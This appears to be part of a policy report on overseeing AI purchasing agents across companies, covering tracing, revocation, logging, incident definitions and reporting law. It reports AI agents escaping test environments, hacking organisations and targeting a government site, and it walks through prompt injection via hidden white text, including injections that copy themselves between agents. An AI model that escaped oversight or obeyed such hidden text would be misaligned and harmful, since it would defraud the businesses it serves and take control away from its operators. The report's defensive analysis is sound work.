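| Which agents took part? | "Client 14" | "Buyer connection 7f3" | No match |
| When did the account change? | 09:04, local time | Nothing | One side only |
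| Which email came before? | 14 emails, without message numbers | "Delivery notice sent" to 61 customers | No clear match |
| Where did the hidden text come from? | Nothing | The finished email, without its sources | Unknown |

The purchasing company and the supplier can agree on the sale because invoices were numbered long before companies had agents. The purchasing company then reads the raw text of the 14 emails, finds the white letters in the supplier's, and concludes that someone broke into the supplier's mailbox. The supplier finds no strange login and suspects that the purchasing company edited the email to avoid paying twice. Neither can show that its own log is unaltered. Nobody looks at the delivery firm's notice, and the other 60 customers get no warning.

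If both companies' agents used shared identifiers and log fields, the supplier's software would put a job number and a record number in the email, and each company would sign its records as it wrote them. Each company would also send a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record to a shared log, so that later edits could be detected.

| Record | Company and agent | Time (UTC) | Action | Earlier records the agent had read |
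|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Supplier, delivery agent | 14:01 | Read the delivery firm's notice | None |
| A2 | Supplier, delivery agent | 14:02 | Sent the email | A1 |
| B1 | Purchasing company, purchasing agent | 14:03 | Read the email | A2 |
| B2 | Purchasing company, purchasing agent | 14:04 | Changed supplier 88's bank account | B1 and 13 other emails |
| B3 | Purchasing company, payment sub-agent | 14:30 | Paid invoice 1047, $990 | B2 and the invoice |

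The investigators start at the payment and work backwards. B3 leads them to the changed account, B2 leads them to the 14 emails, and the email with the white letters leads them to the supplier's records and the altered notice. The supplier then searches for every email that lists A1, finds all 61 and can warn the other customers the same day. The companies may still argue about who should bear the loss, but they agree that the supplier's agent passed on hostile text and that the purchasing agent was able to act on it.

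The shared fields let software list the texts a model received before it made a call, but not identify which of them led to the call, so a person still has to read the 14 emails. As Reid and colleagues point out, a signature commits a company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened. The trace also ends at the thief's bank unless the bank joins the investigation.

### Revocation that other companies honour

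If the purchasing company finds that someone has hijacked its agent, it can cancel the agent's credentials at its own identity server. But the supplier's agent may go on accepting the hijacked agent's orders because it receives no notice of the cancellation.

Reid and colleagues describe a milder case. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, and the negotiation takes several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

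For revocation to work between companies, they would have to standardise at least a credential number, an address for checking the credential's status, and a rule that the other side must check it before any binding step. They would also need to agree on who may cancel a credential and how quickly others must act on a cancellation.

If the buyer's server answered "limit: $10,000", the seller would learn the buyer's highest price. It is safer for the seller to ask whether the agent may accept one particular order, and for the server to answer yes or no. Even then, a seller could find a limit between $0 and $20,000 to the nearest dollar in 15 questions, by asking about invented orders and halving the range each time. The server should therefore answer only about a final order that both agents have signed.

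A cancellation may also arrive just after the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before transactions become final. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses *rollbacks*, standard ways to void or undo an agent's actions. It warns that easy reversals could make developers and users less careful, since someone else would bear part of the cost of a mistake. Merchants would also find demand harder to predict. One remedy it suggests is an insurance charge for access to rollbacks, which would leave some of the cost with the careless user.

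### Leaving an unsafe vendor

Customers who can switch vendors have some power over how safe an agent is. Suppose a company would have to spend $60,000 to move to a safer agent, mostly on rewriting instructions, reconnecting tools and setting permissions. If the old agent's expected fraud loss is $15,840 a month and the new one would prevent it, the move would pay for itself in less than four months. If the expected loss is $1,600 a month, that would take more than three years, and the company would probably stay. If portability cut the cost of moving to $10,000, preventing even the smaller loss would cover it in about six months.

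The minimum here is an export format for instructions, tool connections, stored memory and permissions. Agent Plugins still lacks the permissions.

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues for letting agents connect any service to any other, partly because customers could switch more easily and vendors would have to compete. The paper judges the risks manageable, though it also expects growing networks of AI systems with little human oversight. Competition improves safety only if customers can tell which product is safer; otherwise, easier switching may favour the cheapest agent.

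A dominant vendor also has reasons to resist interoperability requirements. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant cannot move its profile from Yelp to Google, and that an agent developer could similarly limit its reputation system to favour its own agents. An agent that had dealt honestly on one platform for two years would then start with no record on another.

### Comparable data for regulators

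Suppose one company reports three agent incidents in a year and another reports 40. The first made 2,000 payments and counted only thefts. The second made 200,000 payments and also counted every blocked attempt. A regulator who saw only the totals would probably investigate the second company. That would be a mistake, because the first had 1.5 incidents per thousand payments and the second had 0.2, even with its broader definition.

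To be comparable, incident reports need a shared definition of an incident, a severity scale and the total number of actions. They also need the model's name and version, so that a regulator can notice when several companies have trouble with the same product. Notifying the government is one of the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A company that counted only "control incidents", as the agencies define them, would omit the white-letter theft, while another company might include it.

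Chan and colleagues also propose collecting reports from those who deal with an agent. The company that runs an agent may never see how the agent's messages affect someone else's agent, and no vendor can monitor an agent that a person runs on their own computer. A reporting system open to agents could be flooded with plausible false reports, so it would need a way to verify the sender. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as still less mature.

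### More routes for attack, and failures that spread

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists network effects and multi-agent security among seven risk factors for groups of agents. Both matter more as agents become easier to connect.

An attacker who could once reach the purchasing agent only by email could also try its A2A messages, tool lists and revocation notices. A forged notice could stop purchasing at hundreds of companies at once, so these notices need strong proof of who sent them. Chan and colleagues warn that scammers could use a common addressing system to find targets, and that a leaked log of agent IDs could show which agents are worth attacking. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a hidden instruction led an agent to set up a chat connection its owner had never approved and accept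 messages from the attacker's bot.

The risk of spread depends on how many partners each agent has. In the tracing example, the supplier's agent sent the hostile text to 61 customers. If each customer's agent obeys such text 20% of the time, about 12 will be hijacked. If the text also includes an instruction to copy it into outgoing emails, and each agent has 61 partners, every hijacked agent will hijack about 12 more. With five partners each, a hijacked agent hijacks one more on average, and with fewer than five the outbreak tends to die out. To stop the outbreak among agents with 61 partners, companies would have to reduce the attack's success rate to below about 1.6%.

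Cascading failures can also start with an ordinary error, which can grow more harmful as it spreads, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Agents can be too trusting of each other. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive hostile agent in a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Easy switching creates a similar danger. If thousands of buyers' agents see the same small price cut and all move to one seller, the seller may raise its price, and they may all move again. Reid and colleagues compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to US shares briefly losing about $1 trillion in value. They recommend compulsory delays and automatic pauses, which marketplaces could apply more easily if they could recognise agents' orders.

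Some standards would help contain a malicious message spreading among agents. Chan and colleagues propose *agent channels*, which would give agents a separate entrance to an online service. The service could close that channel while the message was spreading and keep serving people through the ordinary website.

### One flaw shared by all

Suppose 1,000 companies are split evenly among ten log and identity systems, and each system has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, flaws affect 50 companies a year. If all 1,000 companies use one system with the same 5% chance, the average is still 50.

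The pattern of failure is very different, though. With ten systems, at least one fails in about 40% of years, and usually only 100 companies have trouble. With one system, there are no failures in 95% of years, but in the other 5% all 1,000 companies have trouble at once, and no unaffected company can take over the work. A common system may attract more testers, and if they reduced the chance of a flaw to 1%, the average would fall to ten companies a year. Whether that is worth the rarer but larger failure depends on what the companies do. Delayed orders for air filters would matter much less than a halt in hospital supplies.

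The internet already has a shared flaw of this kind. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and in its basic form, any network can make a false announcement. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because each gains little from checking announcements until many others do too.

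### Private data in shared records

The trace of the stolen $990 contains business secrets. The supplier's record A1 leads to the names of 61 customers, and the 13 other emails in B2 may contain competitors' quotes. A single database of both companies' records would be a better target for attackers than either company.

They can avoid this if each company keeps its own records and shares only the fingerprints. If a dispute arises, the purchasing company asks about A2, and the supplier sends A2 and A1 without the customer list. Reid and colleagues also suggest that agents work with placeholders such as "customer ID" while separate software fills in the real values for recipients who are allowed to see them.

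A monitor looking for one account number across 30 companies could compare hashes (scrambled versions) of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. But there are so few possible account numbers that an attacker could hash every one and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hashing prevents this, but the companies have to trust whoever holds the key.

Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to legal identities could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary keep the link private and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

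*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner without registering everyone in advance. An investigator places a distinctive phrase, called a canary, in material that the agent will read, and the agent's vendor searches its records for the phrase. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and another type survived paraphrasing. The method could identify the owner of an agent that is harassing a website without giving anyone a permanent ID. It would not find an agent that a thief runs at home without a vendor, and it would not give two companies a shared record of a past payment.

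### Designs fixed too early

MCP shows how quickly a detailed rule could go out of date. Kang and Diponegoro gave the November 2025 version partial credit for audit, in part because its sessions kept track of a connection. The July 2026 version removed the session number. A law from early 2026 that required every agent's log to include that number would have been obsolete within months, or would have kept the protocol's maintainers from removing it.

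The longer companies wait for interoperability requirements, the more incompatible systems they will also have to replace. Reid and colleagues report that agent vendors may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems.

A legislature can reduce the problem by specifying what information a record must contain but not its format. A requirement to identify who authorised the payment would still apply after several new versions of MCP, whereas a requirement to include the MCP session number would have become obsolete after one. This approach allows incompatible formats, so someone still has to choose one and replace it when necessary.

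### What happened when governments required interoperability

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive required banks to let licensed outside firms read a customer's account data or start payments, if the customer agreed. The detailed technical rules took effect in September 2019. They required secure access but no single format, so groups of banks adopted different interfaces, and outside firms had to support several. The European Commission's 2023 review found that the directive had mixed success and that problems with the interfaces continued.

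Britain's competition authority went further and made the nine largest banks build to one standard, with a dedicated body to run the programme. Open banking there had passed 15 million users by July 2025. The single standard probably helped, as did the programme's funding and staff. The European certificates are also a useful precedent for agents. A bank checks an outside firm's certificate before serving the firm, much as a supplier could check a purchasing agent's credential. When a regulator withdraws the firm's licence, someone has to cancel the certificate as well.

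From 2009, the US federal government paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Many of these systems could not easily exchange records. Congress prohibited "information blocking" in 2016, and a 2020 rule gave developers of certified software until the end of 2022 to offer a standard interface based on a format called FHIR.

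In a federal survey for 2023, about seven in ten hospitals said they routinely had information from outside providers available, but only about four in ten said their clinicians routinely used it. A requirement for common agent logs could similarly leave a company with perfect records from every vendor but nobody reading them.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger with smaller messaging services that request it. The requirement covered text messages and files first, with group chats and calls to follow over four years. The connection must preserve end-to-end encryption. In November 2025, Meta announced the first two partners for WhatsApp, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, better-known rivals, had declined because they feared weaker privacy.

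A duty to connect therefore achieves little if the intended partners do not want the connection. This may be less of a problem for agents, since a supplier usually wants to receive a buyer's orders. The privacy objection still applies, because a careful company may refuse to exchange records with a careless one. Chan and colleagues mention the Digital Markets Act as a possible model but leave open whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

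All three mandates mainly gave people and businesses access to data or services, so they are better evidence about making interoperability work than about oversight. US stock markets are a closer comparison. In 2012, after the Flash Crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a consolidated audit trail that links each order from the broker to the final trade. Brokers started reporting to it only in 2020, and in 2025 the commission dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. Regulators can therefore require tracing across companies, but it took eight years for reporting to start in an industry that already had licensed firms and numbered orders.

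### NIST's interoperability profile

Some accounts of NIST's plans mention an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" due in late 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises research, guidelines and other deliverables but does not mention the profile. NIST's more recent work on agents, including the October post by Booth and co-authors, concerns identity.

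The initiative's announcement treats interoperability mostly as a way to increase adoption. It warns of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents cannot work with each other and with digital resources, and it supports industry-led standards and protocols from open-source communities. It also includes research on security and identity, which oversight would need. But an interoperability profile with the same emphasis could help the purchasing agent place orders everywhere and still leave the diverted payment untraceable. To help trace the payment, the profile would have to cover log fields, the record of authority, and revocation between companies.

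### Mandate, procurement condition or voluntary adoption

Governments can require interoperability by law, make it a condition of their purchases, or leave it to industry. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for ISO-like protocols in AI governance, proposes incentives as well as mandates. Governments, funders and large buyers would reward companies that describe their AI risks in a common format. A small company could then prepare one document instead of a separate one for every customer. *Position* also warns that such a document could become "compliance theater" without measures that are hard to game.

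| | Legal mandate | Procurement condition | Voluntary adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Every company the law covers | Vendors that want the contract | Companies that choose to join |
| How the details change | Through new rules, often slowly | With the next contract | With the next release |
| Main weakness | It may fix a poor design | Small buyers have little power | Careless companies can stay out |

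Chan and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that helps its first user from infrastructure that is useful only when other parties recognise it. Software that holds a risky action until a person reviews it is an example of the first kind, and agent IDs are an example of the second. Voluntary adoption suits the first kind better, because a company can benefit without waiting for others to adopt it.

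A company that wants all its agents to keep logs in a common format needs only the cooperation of its vendors. It could ask for this in its contracts, though a vendor might ignore a small customer. A government department or a large retailer could insist, and its vendors would probably sell the same feature to others.

Tracing and revocation between companies work only if both companies take part. An online marketplace can require this of its buyers and sellers in its membership terms, without waiting for a law. For payments outside a marketplace, the case for a legal mandate is stronger, because a careless supplier has little reason to keep records that could prove its own fault. Portability probably needs a mandate too, because vendors have little reason to build export tools that help their customers leave.

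The precedents favour a narrow mandate, with enough time to develop the standard and a body to maintain it. For agents that make payments, a law could begin by requiring a job number, an identifier for the agent, a reference to the authority it used, the time, and a way to check whether that authority is still valid. The law would not need to require the purchasing agent to accept messages from unknown parties.

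## Logs, incident reports and who must be told

A shared job number lets two companies match their records, but each company has to record the right details. The purchasing company learns of the stolen $990 only a month later, when supplier 88 asks for its money. By then the agent has handled another 2,000 invoices, and investigators have to rely on what the software recorded at the time of the theft.

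### What an agent's log has to contain

An ordinary payment log contains the invoice number, the amount, the account and the time. Investigators could use it to find out where the money went, but not why the account changed. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, a general guide for companies, recommends that investigators also examine prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, user actions and configuration. For the purchasing agent, an outsider would need at least the following.

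| Record | Entry for the stolen payment | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The full text sent to the model, including the white letters | The account seems to change for no reason |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and its list of tools | Nobody can repeat the agent's run |
| Tool calls | The change to supplier 88, with the old and new account numbers, and the payment | Nobody can restore the old account or find other changes |
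| Approvals | "None required", and the rule in force that day | Nobody can tell whether a person checked the change |
| Identities | The sub-agent, the purchasing agent and the manager | The payment appears under a shared login |
| Times | 14:04 UTC for the change, 14:30 for the payment | The order of events is uncertain |

The log could also include the model's explanation for the change, but this is weak evidence because a model may act for reasons it does not write down. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that ordinary incident response handles poorly. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend much more than it needs to. If the purchasing company did not know which suppliers' accounts the agent had changed, it would probably stop all payments.

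A better way to find the cause is to repeat the run. An investigator could give a copy of the agent the logged text 100 times with the white letters and 100 times without them. If the copy changed the account 20 times with the letters and never without them, the letters almost certainly caused the change. The test requires the same model version, instructions and tools as the original run. In a workshop abstract that NIST (2026) published, Kyriakos Lambros of the agent security company Zenity calls this material a "reproducibility envelope" and argues that investigations fail if nobody captured it before the incident. Zenity sells products in this area, but the argument is sound. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the company cannot run the test, however good its log is.

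The agent should not be able to edit its own log, and people have to be able to use the log under pressure. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants US federal agencies to plan their logging so that they can use the logs during an attack. The purchasing company could test whether its agent's log is usable by asking someone from another department to trace an old payment within an hour.

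### What logging costs

Storage is cheap for an agent like this one. If each invoice takes 15 calls to the model and each call sends 60 kilobytes of text, 2,000 invoices a month produce 1.8 gigabytes, which costs a few cents to store. Much of that is repetition, because the scaffolding resends the earlier text with every call. A company whose agents hold ten million conversations a month would pay more, especially if it wanted to search all the text quickly.

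Privacy is a bigger problem, because the full inputs include suppliers' emails, competing quotes, bank details and the names of people who never knowingly dealt with the agent. Anyone who broke into the log could read all of this in one place. A log of tool calls may also contain passwords or tokens, so the software should remove them before writing the entry.

The company could keep two logs. One would hold the times, identities, versions and tool names, and many employees could read it. The other would hold the full text in encrypted form, and two people would have to agree to open it. The company would also have to choose when to delete the text. If it deleted the text after 14 days, it would have no text left to examine when supplier 88 complained a month later. Keeping the text for six months would cover most late complaints about invoices, but the company would also be holding other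 people's emails for longer.

### Logging rules and common formats

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not paying invoices, so these requirements would probably apply to a recruitment agent but not to the purchasing agent. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

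The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, standards bodies have to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging in AI systems. It covers AI in general, so developers of agents may still have to decide whether starting a sub-agent, for example, counts as an event.

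OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already gives engineers a more practical format. It defines common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. Each operation becomes a *span*, a record that has a start and an end and can contain other spans. An engineer could open the span for handling an invoice and find the tool calls inside it, with fields for the agent, the model and the conversation.

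By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies and the inputs and results of tool calls, because these may be sensitive. A developer has to choose to record them. This protects suppliers' privacy, but it would also keep the white letters and the thief's account number out of the log. The 2025 versions also had no standard field for a person's approval, so the company would have to add its own.

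### The ten Key Practices

The October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA covers what an organisation should do with such evidence. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

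| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

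The technical controls mostly limit what an agent can reach and let its operator stop it quickly. Several other preparations concern evidence and reports. An organisation should decide in advance which signs indicate an incident and how to score its severity. It should also run drills, work with independent outside auditors, and give affected outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two organisations could score the same event differently.

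The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices are especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. An NSA press release (2026) encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices.

Someone also has to read the logs. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for researchers to go through. The purchasing company has a much easier task, because a person could read all 40 or so changes of bank details each month.

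### Whether the stolen payment is a control incident

In a *control incident*, one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told them to take. The actions must also compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. The policy can be implicit, and an event can count even if it affects no outsider. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

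Older definitions of a cybersecurity incident cover danger to information or a computer system, and violations of law or security policy. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

The theft of the $990 is probably a cybersecurity incident, since a stranger altered the supplier's bank details without authority. It is not primarily a control incident, because the agencies count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also lists prompt injection under attacks on AI systems, separately from harm through misuse or malfunction.

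| Event at the purchasing company | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the white letters and pays the thief | No, an adversary gave the instruction | Yes |
| The agent obeys the white letters, but the database refuses the change | No, and probably not a near-miss | Possibly, if the danger was imminent |
| The agent changes an account unprompted, against its instructions | Yes, if the change is significant | Probably, as a breach of security policy |
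| The agent tries unprompted to raise its own limit, and the payment software refuses | Probably a near-miss | Possibly |
| The agent pays an invoice twice by mistake | Unclear, as this may break an implicit policy | Probably not |

Even a successful theft would not have been a control incident, so a blocked injection is probably not a near-miss. The definition can also cover only part of an episode. If the agent followed the instructions in white letters and then deleted the email without being told to, the deletion might count as a control incident although the theft did not.

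NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. The theft fits that description because the purchasing manager never intended to pay a thief. A company that read only the press release would report an event that the full document excludes.

### What the definition does to incident counts

Suppose that over a year a company receives 24 emails with hidden instructions, and its agent follows the instructions in five of them. The agent also changes one account unprompted and pays three invoices twice. If a regulator asked for control incidents, the company would report one, or four if double payments count. If the regulator asked for every event that lost money or put it at risk, the company would report nine. Including the 19 hostile emails that the agent did not act on would bring the total to 28.

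The classification also depends on the quality of the log. If the company did not keep the text of its emails, investigators would find six unexplained account changes and could easily classify them all as control incidents, when five were thefts by an outsider. A company that improved its logging might then report a fall from six control incidents to one, although its agent behaved as before.

These events are worth separating because they can require different fixes. If an agent breaks its limits unprompted, the developer may have to change the model or its training, whereas after an injection the company can often fix the problem by removing a permission. The separation misleads only when someone treats the number of control incidents as a measure of all the harm agents do. It would be safer to publish that number beside the number of successful attacks on agents.

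The line between misuse and security incidents can also shift. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued in slides for NIST's workshop that misuse becomes a security incident if the system was supposed to refuse the request. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to pay a friend's false invoice, and it does. This is misuse, and it is also a security incident if the company had set the agent to refuse such invoices. A company that adds safeguards could therefore report more security incidents.

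*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of an incident that does not depend on who gave the instruction. Before releasing an advanced system, its provider would make a written case that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of the claims in the written case would count as an incident. The purchasing company could do the same on a smaller scale. If it had claimed that no email could change a supplier's account, the white letters would have disproved the claim, and the theft would count as an incident.

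This definition depends on the provider's claims, so a provider that promised little would have few incidents. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the proposal, acknowledges that any definition is difficult to choose. A company misses threats if the definition is too narrow and wastes its staff's time if it is too wide. If it is too complicated, attackers can do more damage while the company works out whether the event counts as an incident.

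### What NIST learned from its workshop

NIST held its workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Its report on the event, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the main areas for future work:

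- updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare
- improving monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users

The Future Society (2026) identified similar problems in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, an international meeting on AI governance. These include inconsistent definitions, late detection, poor documentation of deployed systems and response plans that exist only on paper. The report collects participants' views, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find missing than of how often incidents happen.

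In the $990 case, the vendor knows which version of the model ran that day, another firm made the email connection, and the purchasing company chose the permissions, so each might expect another to preserve the evidence. A contract could settle this in advance by requiring the vendor to keep the old model available for testing for a set period, such as six months.

In the workshop abstract that NIST published, Lambros argues that companies need to adapt their existing incident plans for AI but don't need an entirely new model. In the purchasing company, the usual steps still apply, but the engineer on call has to cancel the agent's authority as well as disconnect a computer.

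### Whether the practices help victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes writes from the security industry, which sells help to such victims and so has a commercial interest in the objection.

The document recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). Victims can also contact a developer first, through the reporting channel for outsiders in practice 2.

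But suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and alters the purchasing company's supplier records. The company sees a strange login and cannot tell whether it came from a person or an agent, let alone whose agent. Practice 8 helps only if the developer notices the escape, identifies the affected company and decides to contact it. Thousands of escapes may have gone unnoticed, in which case many victims would never be told. The reporting channel is also of little use to a company that does not know which developer to contact.

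Developers can also respond slowly to incidents they know about. Australia's prime minister rebuked OpenAI for its slow response after one of its agents targeted a government website, as Jones (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*.

The objection therefore seems largely right about who the document serves. Practices 8 to 10 would help victims if developers followed them, but victims cannot make developers do so. Victims also need the agent's log, which only the developer has. A legal duty to preserve that log and give the relevant part to the victim would help more than another voluntary practice.

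### Who the law requires companies to tell

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident* to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider at once, and then the authorities.

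California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, so it would not apply to the theft of $990.

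The US has a broader cybersecurity law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. Under the planned rule, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the legal deadline for the rule, and the White House was still reviewing it in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA has meanwhile expanded its incident form with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

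The purchasing company, which does not operate critical infrastructure, would have few legal duties after the theft.

| Who | Why tell them | Must the company do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bank | The bank may still recover the money | Probably, under the terms of the account |
| Supplier 88 | The thief may target its other customers | Only if their contract requires it |
| The agent's vendor | Other customers may have the same weakness | Only if their contract requires it |
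| CISA | It can warn other companies | No |
| An EU authority | It can compare incidents | Probably not, as the agent is not high-risk |

Reporting deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and thoroughness. The 2025 proposal on national security would give AI developers at most 24 hours. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. These workshop slides are about the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its members would have to meet the deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. A regulator can satisfy both concerns by asking for a brief notice first and a full report later. The EU AI Act allows this because a provider may submit an incomplete first report.

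The slides also warn governments not to treat a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. If the purchasing company spent the first hour filling out a report form, it might miss its chance to have the bank stop the transfer.

### How much goes unreported

In January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of victims of the ransomware group Hive had reported the attacks to law enforcement. The FBI could estimate this because its agents had spent months inside Hive's network and could see whom it had attacked. Normally nobody has a list of victims to compare with the reports.

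Aviation has better reporting, partly because a crash is hard to hide. US aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for smaller errors since 1976. It removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

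Even so, many minor events go unreported. Richard Dolbeer, who studied the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, estimated that people reported about 39% of collisions at larger airports in 2004–2008, up from about 20% in the early 1990s. Reporting was largely voluntary. Because the share of collisions reported had risen, anyone who looked only at the number of reports could have greatly overestimated how much the danger from birds was growing.

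Agent incidents are probably more like ransomware attacks than plane crashes. A company can hide the theft of $990, and it may fear that admitting it would hurt its reputation. Protection like that given to pilots who report mistakes could help. For instance, regulators could agree not to penalise a company for an honest mistake that it reported promptly.

Incomplete reporting is more of a problem for measuring how common attacks are than for detecting large campaigns. If a thief used the same bank account against 30 companies and each independently had a 20% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 99% chance of at least two reports, enough for an analyst to notice the repeated account number. With only five victims, the chance would fall to 26%, and the thief could probably move on before anyone connected the cases.

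## Testing, audit and certification of agents

Incident reports come after a failure, and companies file few of them. Before buying an agent, a company can ask the vendor for other evidence. In a *test*, someone runs the agent and records what it does. In an *audit*, someone compares an organisation's records and practices with a list of requirements. A *certificate* is an outside body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard.

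### Organisation, product or deployment

An assessor can examine the vendor as an organisation, the agent it sells, or the agent as one customer has set it up. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

| Object | Typical evidence | Still unknown to the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's management system | Policies, risk registers, interviews with staff | How often the agent obeys hidden instructions |
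| The agent as a product | Attacks on the vendor's standard version | How the agent behaves with this company's tools and permissions |
| One deployment | Attacks on a copy of the purchasing agent, and a review of its permissions | How the agent will behave after the next change |

The white-letter theft depended on the combination of permissions the purchasing company gave its agent. The vendor could hold one certificate for its management and another for its product, and neither assessor would have seen that combination. A deployment usually has only one owner, who therefore has to assess it or pay someone else to.

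### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must record which it uses and justify leaving out the others.

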